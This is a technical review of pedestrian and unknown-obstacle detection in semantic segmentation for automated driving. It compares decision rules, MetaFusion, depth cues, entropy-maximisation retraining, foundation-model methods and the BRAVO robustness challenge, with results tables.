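The Bayes rule labels the pixel road, and the maximum-likelihood rule labels it person. The maximum-likelihood rule would have chosen person even with a person score of 0.009. The scores are invented, but the priors come from a Volkswagen dataset of 20,000 European traffic images. *Application of Decision Rules for Handling Class Imbalance in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the averages for person and sign, and its pixel counts imply the value for road.

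Dividing by the prior implicitly sets a penalty for each error. Rottmann and colleagues show that the rule minimises the expected penalty if the penalty for missing a class is inversely proportional to the class's frequency. In the example, labelling a person as road is penalised 0.25 / 0.0022 = 114 times as heavily as labelling road as a person. Rottmann and colleagues present the rule as a way around the ethical problem of choosing such numbers by hand, but it sets them according to how often people appear in the training images, which has nothing to do with how bad it is to hit a person. Tian, Mithun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Striking the Right Balance* that a rare class is also not necessarily a hard one, and that constantly giving rare classes more weight during training can produce excessive false positives.

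The priors vary across the image. The Volkswagen training images show no pedestrians near the top, so the network is biased against predicting one there, even though a person on a steep street could appear at that height. Chan and colleagues smoothed the priors and set a minimum of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing a person score of 0.001 by that minimum gives 100, which is higher than almost any other class's result. The rule can therefore find people in unusual places, but it also produces false segments in regions where a class almost never occurs.

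On 200 test images from the Volkswagen dataset, the share of people missed completely fell by about half, from 36% to 17%, although the reduction given in the abstract is 61%. The number of predicted person segments rose from 289 to 857, while the images contained only 368 real ones. Chan and colleagues concluded that the rule was not reliable enough to use alone.

### Filtering the extra segments

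MetaFusion uses the maximum-likelihood labels only as a source of candidates. It works in four steps:

1. The network processes the image once, and both rules are applied to the same softmax output.
2. Every "human" segment from the maximum-likelihood rule that shares no pixel with a "human" segment from the Bayes rule becomes a candidate. If they do overlap, the Bayes rule has already found the person, and its outline stays.
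3. A rating model predicts whether each candidate overlaps a real person. It uses boosted trees and 56 measurements, including MetaSeg's dispersion and size, the segment's position and the classes around it.
4. Accepted candidates become part of the final image as "human". All other pixels keep their Bayes label.

In the road example, the 500 doubtful pixels would now form a separate segment with its own average. This adds little computation because the network doesn't have to run again.

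Chan and colleagues first tried the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after removing 90% of one class from the training data. Across ten networks, each with a different rare class, the Bayes rule missed an average of 611 images of the rare class and raised 39 false alarms. MetaFusion missed 415 and raised 143, so it made fewer errors in total. But the test images contained all ten classes equally often, so dividing by the training frequencies corrected a real mismatch between the training and test data. On the road, people are rare in the test images too, so the same correction should increase the total number of errors.

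### Results for people on Cityscapes

The main experiment used the 500 Cityscapes validation images and the same two types of network as the MetaSeg tests, MobilenetV2 and the stronger Xception65. Chan and colleagues merged pedestrians and riders into one "human" class and calculated the priors for eight broad categories instead of 19 classes. Poles, walls and fences are about as rare as pedestrians in Cityscapes, so separate priors could have favoured a pole over a person. They fitted the rating model on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts.

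The baselines were the Bayes rule and a series of compromises between it and the maximum-likelihood rule. Each compromise replaces the prior p with (1 − α) + αp, so α = 0 gives the Bayes rule and α = 1 gives the maximum-likelihood rule. Most of the change happens when α is close to 1. With the priors from the worked pixel, the weight of person relative to road is about 3 at α = 0.9, 21 at α = 0.99 and 114 at α = 1.

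Each cell gives missed people, then false-positive "human" segments, over all 500 images:

| α | MobilenetV2, rule alone | MobilenetV2, MetaFusion | Xception65, rule alone | Xception65, MetaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes) | 839 / 865 | – | 679 / 774 | – |
| 0.90 | 631 / 1,644 | 720 / 1,167 | 530 / 1,314 | 614 / 1,055 |
| 0.95 | 571 / 1,988 | 670 / 1,169 | 487 / 1,579 | 583 / 1,079 |
| 0.99 | 496 / 2,827 | 611 / 1,247 | 433 / 2,068 | 549 / 1,103 |
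| 1 (maximum likelihood) | 476 / 4,885 | 553 / 1,606 | 421 / 3,003 | 508 / 1,272 |

With MobilenetV2 and α = 1, MetaFusion found 286 of the 839 people that the Bayes rule had missed. It also added 741 false positives, or 2.6 for each person found, compared with 11 without the filter. The average IoU across classes fell from 68.4% to 68.0%, whereas the maximum-likelihood rule alone lowered it to 60.0%.

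A fairer comparison uses settings with similar numbers of false positives. For MobilenetV2, the rule alone at α = 0.9 gives 1,644 false positives and 631 missed people, while MetaFusion at α = 1 gives 1,606 and 553. MetaFusion finds 78 more people with 38 fewer false positives. For Xception65, it finds only 22 more people in the same comparison, because a more confident network produces fewer candidates to filter and fewer examples for fitting the rating model.

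With MobilenetV2, moving from α = 0.99 to α = 1 finds another 58 people but adds 359 false positives, about six for each additional person found. MetaFusion makes at least as many total errors as the Bayes rule at every setting. It is worth using only if missing a person is clearly worse than a false alarm, which is a reasonable view in automated driving.

The experiment may also overstate the benefit for pedestrians. The rating model's most important measurement, by far, was whether a candidate bordered a bicycle. That is good evidence that the candidate is a rider, but a pedestrian crossing the road alone lacks this clue. Since the results combine pedestrians and riders, some of the 286 people may be cyclists whose bicycles the network had already found.

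### Adding depth from the same camera

Even the full maximum-likelihood rule missed 476 of the 839 people with MobilenetV2 and 421 of the 679 with Xception65. If a pedestrian's pixels score 0.999 for road and 0.001 for person, the ratios in the worked example become 4.0 for road and 0.45 for person, and both rules choose road. Neither rule then produces a candidate, so no filter can recover the pedestrian.

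A second source of evidence might find such people. Maag and Rottmann (2022), in *False Negative Reduction in Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift using Depth Estimation*, ran the camera image through a network that estimates the distance at each pixel. A second network used only this depth map to separate road users from the background. Where it found a road user and the ordinary network did not, the method gave the pixel the road-user class with the highest softmax score. In the example, the pixel could be labelled "person" even with a score of 0.001 for that class. A rating model based on MetaSeg removed suspected false positives.

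All the segmentation networks were trained on Cityscapes. The tests also covered three datasets with a domain shift. A2D2 shows German city streets, motorways and country roads, LostAndFound has small obstacles on the road, and India Driving has unfamiliar streets, animals and auto rickshaws. Maag and Rottmann combined two segmentation networks, DeepLabv3+ and the weaker DualGCNet, with two depth networks, BTS and Monodepth2. The table shows the percentage of real foreground objects found when 80% of the predicted segments are correct.

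| Dataset | DeepLabv3+ | with BTS | with Monodepth2 | DualGCNet | with BTS | with Monodepth2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 94.5 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 92.2 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| A2D2 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 58.7 | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| LostAndFound | 39.4 | 45.1 | 48.1 | 36.1 | 40.1 | 44.2 |
| India Driving | 88.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.2 | 92.5 | 92.2 |

Depth helped in most cases, but on A2D2 it made DualGCNet much worse. The cause seems to be the rating model, which had learned from Cityscapes which segments to discard. After that model was retrained on about 100 A2D2 images, DualGCNet with BTS found 80.6% instead of 26.9%. The published table doesn't show how much DualGCNet alone would have gained from the same retraining, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to depth. A manufacturer would also need labelled images from each new environment, a serious limitation for a method meant to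 cope with unfamiliar ones.

Filtering helps even on Cityscapes, the dataset the network was trained on. Without depth or filtering, DeepLabv3+ had an F1 score of 84.0%. This score is high only when a method finds most real objects and raises few false alarms. Adding depth from BTS cut it to 43.2%, and filtering then raised it to 95.8%. DeepLabv3+ with filtering but no depth reached 94.7%. Both filtered scores use the best threshold for each test, which a developer would not know in advance.

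For people alone, the benefit under domain shift is less certain. With DeepLabv3+, depth raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 6 to 9 points on A2D2 and India Driving. But the best F1 score rose by less than 2 points on A2D2 and stayed level or fell on India Driving. Outlines also became less accurate, and average IoU across classes on Cityscapes fell by 4.7 points with BTS and 6.0 with Monodepth2.

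Depth estimation also takes more computation than MetaFusion, because two additional networks must run alongside the original one. Since the depth map comes from the same camera, glare or darkness that makes the segmentation network miss a pedestrian may make the depth network miss them too.

### Which missed people and false alarms matter

Later work, mainly on the labels, has changed how the MetaFusion counts should be read. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts check the same 500 Cityscapes validation images and found that the original labels missed 11.1% of visible objects across eight classes. That figure is for box labels and is not specific to people, but the unlabelled objects in the four datasets they studied were mostly small, partly hidden or in dense groups. The extra people that MetaFusion found in its published example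 image were also small and barely visible. Some of its "false positives" may therefore be real people, and the true number of missed people may be higher than 839. The rating model learned from the same labels, so it may also have learned to reject real people whom the annotators had overlooked.

Other researchers have kept to errors that are easier to locate. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) distinguishes missed people from false ones in driving scenes but covers only the false ones. The 2026 re-test of MetaSeg by Kang and colleagues also rated only segments that the network had predicted. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), which deals with pedestrians missing from human-made labels, gives a practical reason: finding them means searching the whole image.

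The counts also give the same weight to a person far down the pavement as to one directly in front of the car. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) propose distinguishing pedestrians by the car's stopping distance. They calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h, with poor grip and 0.4 seconds of processing time, needs 22 metres to stop. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in a Cityscapes image. By the same formula, a car at 50 km/h needs about 45 metres, where a pedestrian is only about 90 pixels tall. A pedestrian who appears small enough to be beyond the stopping distance on a side street can therefore be within it on a faster main road.

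Feifel and colleagues also separate false detections close to real pedestrians from "ghosts" that appear elsewhere, and argue that ghosts disrupt driving most. With MobilenetV2, MetaFusion at α = 1 produces 3.2 false "human" segments per image, compared with 1.7 under the Bayes rule. A planner could probably ignore many of the extra ones if they lie on distant pavements, but ghosts in the car's lane could cause repeated braking. In the Volkswagen test, the maximum-likelihood rule roughly halved the number of missed people at every object size, but that was before any filtering. The MetaFusion results are not broken down by size or position, so we can't tell how many of the 286 people it found were close enough to require braking, or how many of its false alarms were in the car's path.

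## Unknown obstacles on the road

A network trained on Cityscapes assigns every pixel one of 19 classes, which include neither tyres nor deer. It may label a tyre that has come off a lorry as road or car, and a deer as a person. MetaFusion can't find such objects, because dividing by class frequency only moves pixels between the existing classes.

The network may also be confident in its wrong label. Softmax compares the classes only with each other, so the tyre only has to look more like a car than like any other class on the list, even if the resemblance is weak. The pixel on the person's coat had logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a top score of 0.844. If an unfamiliar pattern doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 2, the top score rises to 0.980, although there is no more evidence about what the object is.

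In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) tested the usual uncertainty measures on photographs of 388 obstacles on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Flagging pixels with a low top softmax score missed 255 obstacles, even by the most lenient criterion, and raised 1,494 false alarms. Methods that compare several versions of a network missed more. An ensemble of networks missed 335 obstacles, and repeated passes through a network with random parts switched off missed 351. These methods should have worked better, since an unknown object is a textbook case of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing training examples.

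A network can be given a twentieth class for "anything else", but it needs examples to learn that class. One network that learned it from Cityscapes objects outside the other nineteen classes missed 350 of the 388 obstacles.

### Raising entropy with stand-in objects

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020) argue in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* that the objects outside the labelled classes in Cityscapes are too uniform to prepare a network for everything that can land on a road. To represent unknown objects, they used pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They removed small pictures and any that showed a Cityscapes class such as person or car, which left 46,751. In each pass through the 2,975 Cityscapes training images, they mixed in 297 random COCO pictures. The main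 network made four passes, so it saw at most 1,188 COCO pictures.

The aim was to keep the network's scores sharp on street scenes and spread them out on the stand-ins. The combined loss is

L = (1 − λ) ℓ_in + λ ℓ_out

For a street pixel, ℓ_in = −log p(true class), the usual penalty for a low score on the right label. For a stand-in pixel, which has no right label,

ℓ_out = −(log p₁ + … + log p_q) / q

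Training averages each term over its own pixels. With three classes, a stand-in pixel with scores of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 has an ℓ_out of 2.85. Scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 lower it to 1.20, and three equal scores give the minimum, log 3 = 1.10. Equal scores also give the maximum entropy, so minimising ℓ_out raises the entropy.

The weight λ was 0.9, which gives the stand-ins nine times the weight of the street scenes. This is less risky for street labeling than it sounds, because the network already labeled streets well, so street pixels contributed little to the loss anyway. The retraining was also short and used small steps.

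A monitor can then compute the normalised entropy E at each pixel and flag those where E reaches a threshold t. Connected flagged pixels form one suspected object. Chan and colleagues ruled out thresholds below 0.3 because they marked too many ordinary pixels as "unknown". With 19 classes, a pixel whose probability is split evenly between two classes has an E of 0.24 and is not flagged at a threshold of 0.3, while an even three-way split gives 0.37 and is flagged. The boundary between road and pavement can therefore stay unflagged.

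Many flagged regions still contain no unknown object, so the last step is a meta classifier, like MetaSeg's, that predicts whether each region overlaps one. The regions here are patches of high entropy, whereas MetaSeg's are patches of one class, and the classifier's inputs include how much the dispersion varies within each patch.

### Results on LostAndFound and Fishyscapes

The test images came from LostAndFound, with 1,203 scenes recorded in Germany of small obstacles in front of the car, and from Fishyscapes, with 30 Cityscapes images into which its makers had pasted foreign objects. Two pixel-level measures are common in this field. AuPRC, or average precision, is the area under the precision-recall curve. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

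Retraining raised the AuPRC from 46% to 76% on LostAndFound and from 28% to 81% on Fishyscapes. FPR95 fell from 35% to 9% and from 18% to 5%, respectively. In ordinary segmentation, the average IoU on Cityscapes fell only from 90% to 89%. It fell further for a weaker network, DualGCN, from 80% to 76%, even though its λ was only 0.25, so other networks may lose more than the strong one did.

The table counts errors by whole object to show what each step contributed. The errors are for LostAndFound at a threshold of 0.3, and an object counts as found if at least one pixel overlaps.

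| | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 7,349 | 218 | 7,567 |
| Original network with meta classifier | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retrained network | 8,068 | 191 | 8,259 |
| Retrained network with meta classifier | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The abstract reports 52% fewer errors, comparing the full method's 598 errors with the 1,242 that the original network made without a meta classifier at its own best threshold, 0.6. Adding the meta classifier to the original network reduces the total to 714, which accounts for 528 of the 644 errors removed. Retraining then removes another 122 false alarms but adds six misses. Retraining has a larger effect at stricter thresholds. At 0.5, with the meta classifier in both cases, it cuts missed objects from 686 to 447 but raises false alarms from 94 to 145.

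Most of the gain comes from the meta classifier, which the researchers fitted on LostAndFound itself, leaving out one segment at a time and testing on that segment. According to Chan, Lis and colleagues, the LostAndFound test images are closely spaced video frames that show nine types of object in 13 scenes. The meta classifier had therefore probably been trained on the same object a few frames earlier or later, an advantage it would not have when a car meets a new object on a new road.

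The false-alarm count also covers only the road. In one published example, the network flagged a rubbish bin in the background, and the evaluation ignored it. Even the full method missed 308 obstacles, nearly one in five of the roughly 1,660 implied by the published F1 scores.

### Scoring whole obstacles

Chan, Lis and colleagues built the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark because older test sets had few kinds of object or used objects pasted into the images. Most of them also published their labels, which lets developers tune a method to those labels. The team keeps its own labels private and scores submissions on its own server.

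The benchmark has two tasks. In the anomaly task, a method must find anything that fits no Cityscapes class, anywhere in the image. Its dataset, RoadAnomaly21, has 100 photographs from the web with 26 types of object, some of which fill 40% of the image. It is sometimes unclear whether an object counts as unknown. An auto rickshaw could be an odd car or something new, but the planner needs a clear road either way. In the obstacle task, a method must therefore find every object on the road ahead, known or unknown. Its dataset, RoadObstacle21, has 327 photographs from Switzerland and Germany, and the obstacles make up about 0.1% of the pixels.

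Like the average IoU, pixel scores give large objects more weight. Suppose a picture shows a crate of 9,900 pixels close to the car and a tyre of 100 pixels further down the road. A detector that marks only the crate misses one of the two obstacles, but it finds 99% of the obstacle pixels with no false positives. Its FPR95 is 0%, because it reaches 95% of the obstacle pixels without the tyre.

Chan, Lis and colleagues therefore also score each obstacle separately, using a version of MetaSeg's adjusted IoU. Here the adjustment reduces the penalty when one predicted region covers two neighbouring obstacles. If a 210-pixel region covers two 100-pixel boxes and the 10-pixel gap between them, the ordinary IoU for either box is 100 / 210 = 0.48. Leaving out the other box's pixels raises it to 100 / 110 = 0.91. An obstacle counts as found if its adjusted IoU exceeds a threshold, and a predicted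 region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on real obstacles. The benchmark combines missed obstacles and false alarms in an F1 score, averaged over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

Entropy maximisation, the COCO retraining without its meta classifier, had an AuPRC of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, both the best of the 11 methods tested. It still missed 136 of the 388 obstacles at the most lenient threshold, which requires an adjusted IoU above 0.25, and 177 at a threshold of 0.5. Some of the 136 may have been partly marked, but a few marked pixels on an obstacle are of little use to a planner.

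These results also depend on a well-chosen threshold. By default, the benchmark uses the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 on the test labels, which are unavailable while driving. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues say that choosing a threshold is itself difficult, and that scoring pixel by pixel often fragments obstacles and raises many false alarms.

### Foundation models without extra training

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on huge, varied datasets. Because this data covers far more than street scenes, researchers have asked whether these models can detect unknown objects without stand-in examples or retraining.

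Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, used InternImage, a foundation model that already had a version adapted to Cityscapes, without training it further to find unknown objects. Their method takes the network's internal description of each part of the image and sorts these descriptions into five groups with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. If more than 30% of a group's pixels have a highest logit below 1.5, the method marks the whole group as unknown.

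On RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 photographs, the method had an average precision of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%, so catching 95% of the obstacle pixels would mean flagging well over half of the ordinary ones. The same paper's comparison table lists 85.6% and 9.8% for cDNP, an earlier training-free method that compares each pixel's description with its nearest neighbours among stored training examples. The five groups are a likely weakness, because a distant tyre is too small to get its own group and will probably be grouped with the road. Nayal and colleagues found that larger objects were the ones detected consistently as the number of groups changed.

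In September 2026, Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, reversed the problem. An unknown object can look like anything, but a road is fairly predictable, so they look for places where the road seems to be interrupted. The method uses SAM 2, a foundation model that outlines whatever a user points at, and has four steps:

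1. It gives SAM 2 three points low in the image as examples of road, two points high up as examples of other things, and a box around the lowest 70% of the image.
2. SAM 2 returns a logit for "road" at each pixel. The suspicion score is 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−logit)), so a logit of 3 gives 0.05 and a logit of −3 gives 0.95. Connected pixels above 0.5 within the road area become candidates.
3. It discards candidates smaller than 200 pixels as noise, along with large ones that touch the bottom edge of the image, which are usually the car's own bonnet.
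4. A second foundation model, Depth Anything V2, estimates relative depth on a scale from 0 to 1. If the median depth of a candidate differs by less than 0.001 from that of the surrounding ring of road, the method treats the candidate as flat and discards it.

The prompts given to SAM 2 strongly affect its results. With a single point on the road, the AuPRC on LostAndFound was 4.5%. Using the five points raised it to 24.5%, and adding the box raised it to 71.1%. On SOS, a set of street videos with obstacles, the depth check raised the F1 for whole obstacles from 23.0% to 33.7%, but on LostAndFound it added less than a percentage point.

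Varghese and colleagues compare their method mainly with others that need no stand-ins for unknown objects, and it clearly outperforms them on roads. Entropy maximisation with COCO is six years older but harder to beat. The table gives the AuPRC of each method in per cent, with the plain softmax score for reference.

| | RoadObstacle21 | LostAndFound | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax score | 15.7 | 30.1 | 28.0 |
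| SAM 2 with depth | 51.3 | 71.5 | 14.6 |
| Entropy maximisation with COCO | 85.1 | 77.9 | 85.5 |

On RoadAnomaly21, the SAM 2 method does no better than chance, given that about 14% of the scored pixels there belong to anomalies. This is partly because many of those objects aren't on the road, and the method is designed to treat everything off the road alike. But on LostAndFound it had a lower FPR95 than entropy maximisation, 3.2% against 9.7%.

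The method's assumptions could also fail in traffic. If an obstacle lies directly in front of the car, one of the three "road" points may land on it and mark it as road in the prompt to SAM 2, a risk that Varghese and colleagues acknowledge. The 200-pixel minimum removes anything smaller than about 14 by 14 pixels, which would include some distant obstacles. The benchmark discards only predictions below 50 pixels on the obstacle task.

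*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) takes the road area from an ordinary segmentation network, fills in its outline and treats gaps in the road area as possible unknown objects. CLIP, a foundation model that matches pictures with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If a description matches with a confidence above 0.8, the method marks the gap as normal. This removes ordinary cars and pedestrians from the list of unknown objects, as intended. But if the segmentation network has mislabelled a pedestrian whom CLIP recognises, the method also discards that gap, which a planner would want to know about.

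### The leading methods in 2026

Foundation models have done more for methods that add some training. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, published a comparison in July 2026 that includes their own method. These were the highest average precisions on four test sets:

| Test set | Leading method | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | MultiShiftSeg | 95.3% | 0.07% |
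| RoadAnomaly | PixOOD | 96.4% | 4.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |

LARAD and PixOOD both build on DINOv2, a foundation model that learned general visual features from images. Pixel-level scores are now very high on some datasets, but no method leads on all of them, and the same method can score well on one and poorly on another. PixOOD has an average precision of 96.4% on RoadAnomaly but only 68.9% on RoadAnomaly21, an enlarged and cleaned-up version of the same collection. Its FPR95 rises from 4.3% to 54.3%. LARAD leads on RoadAnomaly21, but its average precision is only 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the very small, isolated obstacles in that dataset.

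Published scores for the same method sometimes differ. Mu and colleagues report 85.4% for the RbA method on RoadAnomaly, while Nayal and colleagues report 90.3%. Different versions of the method may explain the gap, but it is larger than many of the differences between the leading methods.

Scores for whole obstacles are also lower. Mask2Anomaly, a 2023 method, has an average precision of 93.3% on RoadObstacle21 in the comparison by Mu and colleagues. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports Mask2Anomaly's F1 for whole obstacles as 69.8%. A manufacturer choosing a monitor should check the F1 for whole obstacles first, because a car can collide with an obstacle of any size.

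### Stand-ins, real surprises and harmless marks

Training with stand-ins works only if the network learns something that also applies to objects it has never seen. The retrained network did so to a fair extent, flagging most LostAndFound objects although none had appeared in its training. The test was a little easy, however, because some test objects resemble stand-ins, as Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk note. Dogs, for example, resemble the cats in COCO.

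Mu and colleagues suspect that networks trained on pasted objects learn to detect odd textures, because an object cut from a COCO photograph doesn't match the texture and lighting of the street. Such a network may miss a traffic cone or a rubbish bin in the middle of the lane, since both have familiar textures and only their position is wrong. Mu and colleagues therefore moved objects within Cityscapes images from the background onto the road, had people remove implausible results, and trained on more than 6,000 of these images as well as conventional ones.

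The argument is persuasive, but the benchmark results only partly support it. LARAD leads the anomaly task, but position matters most on the obstacle task, and there its average precision of 90.6% is below that of several methods the paper criticises, including RbA and Mask2Anomaly. LARAD also has a different architecture from most of its rivals, so its scores can't show how much the relocated objects helped.

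Harmless things cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Varghese and colleagues found that SAM 2 flagged manhole covers, lane markings, shadow edges and rough asphalt as suspicious. Their depth check can remove such flat patches, but it can also remove a flat hazard such as a spill, which they consider less dangerous than an object that sticks up. Fallen leaves would probably be harder to filter out, because a wet heap rises slightly above the road like a real obstacle, even though the car can drive over it.

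The LostAndFound results allow only a rough estimate of how often such alarms would occur on the road. The full COCO method raised 290 false alarms in 1,203 images, or about one in every four. At that rate, it would raise about 8,700 false alarms an hour with a camera delivering 10 images per second. Many would be repeated detections of the same mark, and if each mark were flagged in 20 images, about 430 separate false alarms would remain. Most drives include few lost tyres or none, so nearly every flag would be false. A planner could slow down slightly or check the spot with another sensor instead of braking.

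Lidar is the natural choice for that check, but it also has trouble with unknown objects. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined lidar with eight cameras and tested the result on STU, a set of recorded drives with real unexpected objects. Adding the cameras raised average precision from 27.5% for the original lidar method to 35.7%, and lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 10.6%. The 1,960 test scans had an average of about 45 points each on unexpected objects. To catch 95% of those points, the system also flagged about 10,500 ordinary points per scan.

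## The BRAVO challenge: quality estimates in bad weather and unfamiliar scenes

Fog can make a segmentation network miss a pedestrian, and a monitor that relies on the network's confidence can flag the error only if that confidence drops there. Most of the MetaSeg results come from clear-weather images similar to the training data, so they don't show whether confidence is still lower where the network makes errors after a domain shift.

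Researchers at the French laboratory valeo.ai organised the BRAVO challenge in 2024. Teams trained networks on permitted street scenes, and the organisers scored their labels and confidence on images with bad weather, lens flare and unfamiliar objects. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) report nearly 100 submissions in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*.

### Training data and test images

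In Track 1, teams could train only on Cityscapes. In Track 2, they could also use four other datasets of real street images (BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas, India Driving and WildDash 2) and two synthetic ones (GTA5 and SHIFT). Both tracks used the 19 Cityscapes classes.

Two of the six groups of test images were real. One came from ACDC, a dataset of street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow, and the other from the SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs of unknown objects. The organisers made the other four groups by altering Cityscapes validation images. They added raindrops on the lens to 500 images, light flares to 308 and objects from 26 unfamiliar classes to 656. In another group of 329 images, they gave the road and pavement random backgrounds.

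Artificial rain is a useful test only if it predicts performance in real rain. Vu and colleagues measured the correlation between the submissions' scores on different groups of images. Scores on images with artificial raindrops had a correlation of 0.80 with scores in real rain, but only 0.64 with scores at night. Scores in real fog had almost no correlation with scores on the photographs of unknown objects (−0.03), so a developer can't use one of these tests in place of the other.

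### Six measures and one score

For every pixel, each entry gave a class and a confidence value. The organisers left out pixels that an inserted object or the brightest part of a flare covered, and computed six measures from the rest:

- Average IoU measures the labels alone.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.
- AUROC is the chance that a random correct pixel has higher confidence than a random wrong one.
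- FPR@95 is the share of wrong pixels a monitor accepts when its threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the correct ones.
- AUPR-Error is roughly the share of low-confidence pixels that really are wrong, averaged over thresholds.
- AUPR-Success is the equivalent for high-confidence pixels that are correct.

Vu and colleagues describe the last four as measures of calibration, but they depend only on how the pixels rank.

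Three more measures test whether low confidence identifies the pixels of unknown objects. The organisers first subtracted from 1 any measure for which lower is better. They then combined the first six measures into a semantic score and the other three into an unknown-object score, and combined those two scores into the BRAVO Index. Each combination uses the harmonic mean, which for two scores a and b is 2ab / (a + b) and is closer to the lower one. The entry PhyFea had a semantic score of 66.3 and an unknown-object score of 22.5, so its index was 33.6, whereas an ordinary average would have been 44.4.

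### The leading entries

The table shows the best entry from each leading team in each track, and the strongest baseline in each track.

| Entry | Track | Semantic score | Unknown-object score | BRAVO Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD | 1 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| InternImage-OOD | 2 | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| PixOOD | 1 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble | 1 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| PixOOD | 2 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
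| Ensemble | 2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 1 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| FAMix (baseline) | 2 | 49.5 | 18.4 | 26.8 |

DINOv2-OOD, from Eindhoven University of Technology, won by more than 15 points, almost entirely because of its higher scores on unknown objects. A team from McGill University also submitted HMSA, an ordinary segmentation network, on its own. HMSA's semantic score was 70.6, slightly above the winner's, but its unknown-object score of 24.2 lowered its index to 36.0.

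The organisers were surprised that the extra training data in Track 2 didn't produce better results. The comparison between tracks is weak, because the winning team is missing from the Track 2 results. One version of PixOOD competed in both tracks, and its index rose only from 59.4 to 60.8 when BDD100K was added to its training data. Its semantic score rose from 46.1 to 52.3, while its unknown-object score fell from 83.5 to 72.7. The extra data may have helped with weather and hurt performance on unknown objects, although the team also trained on smaller crops in Track 2.

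### What the winner suggests about pretraining

DINOv2 learned its visual features from a very large collection of images without human labels. The Eindhoven team added a single linear layer to turn these features into class logits, then trained the whole network on Cityscapes. They used the highest softmax score as the confidence value.

To measure the effect of pretraining, the team trained a second network of the same size as its smallest DINOv2 version, but started it from DeiT III, which was pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1K collection. Its index was 54.1, compared with 69.9 for the DINOv2 version. Pretraining clearly mattered, but DINOv2 and DeiT III differ in both the amount of data and the training method, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Larger DINOv2 versions raised the index to 75.5 and then 77.2, but the largest scored 76.1.

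The winning network divided the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The same network with 16-by-16 patches, which needs less computation, had a slightly lower index but scored higher on the real bad-weather images (69.4 against 67.3).

Later work hasn't fully confirmed DINOv2's advantage. In *U-SEG* (2026), DINOv2 segmented Cityscapes less well than ResNet50, a much older type of network, despite longer training and several other attempts to improve it. On the more varied ADE20K dataset, a small DINOv2 easily beat ResNet50. *U-SEG* attributes the poor Cityscapes result to that dataset's lack of variety, but that can't fully explain it, because the BRAVO winner also used only Cityscapes for its final training. How a team adapts a foundation model probably matters as much as which model it chooses.

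The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) page announces a second round with the same six groups of test images and a new track for networks trained only on synthetic data. The page gives rules and dates but no scores. A newer contest, held with the CVPR 2026 conference, uses *WeatherProof* (2024), a dataset of about 174,000 images that pairs bad-weather pictures with clear ones of the same scene. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (Chai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry trained on the bad-weather images without using their labels. Such a test measures how well a network can learn bad weather, rather than how well it handles images unlike those it trained on, as BRAVO does.

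### Segmentation, calibration and ranking

In fog, a network can segment well, be calibrated, or give wrong pixels lower confidence than correct ones, and none of these guarantees the others. For example, a network that gives every pixel a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 50%, because wrong and correct pixels get the same confidence.

Four Track 1 networks show how far the measures can diverge. The figures are percentages, averaged over all groups of test images except the SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs.

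| Network | Average IoU | ECE | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest DINOv2, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 5.0 | 87.9 | 63.6 |
| Largest DINOv2, linear layer | 77.6 | 1.8 | 92.3 | 37.6 |
| McGill ensemble | 73.9 | 52.7 | 92.5 | 34.7 |
| Small DeiT III, linear layer | 44.9 | 1.7 | 89.2 | 54.2 |
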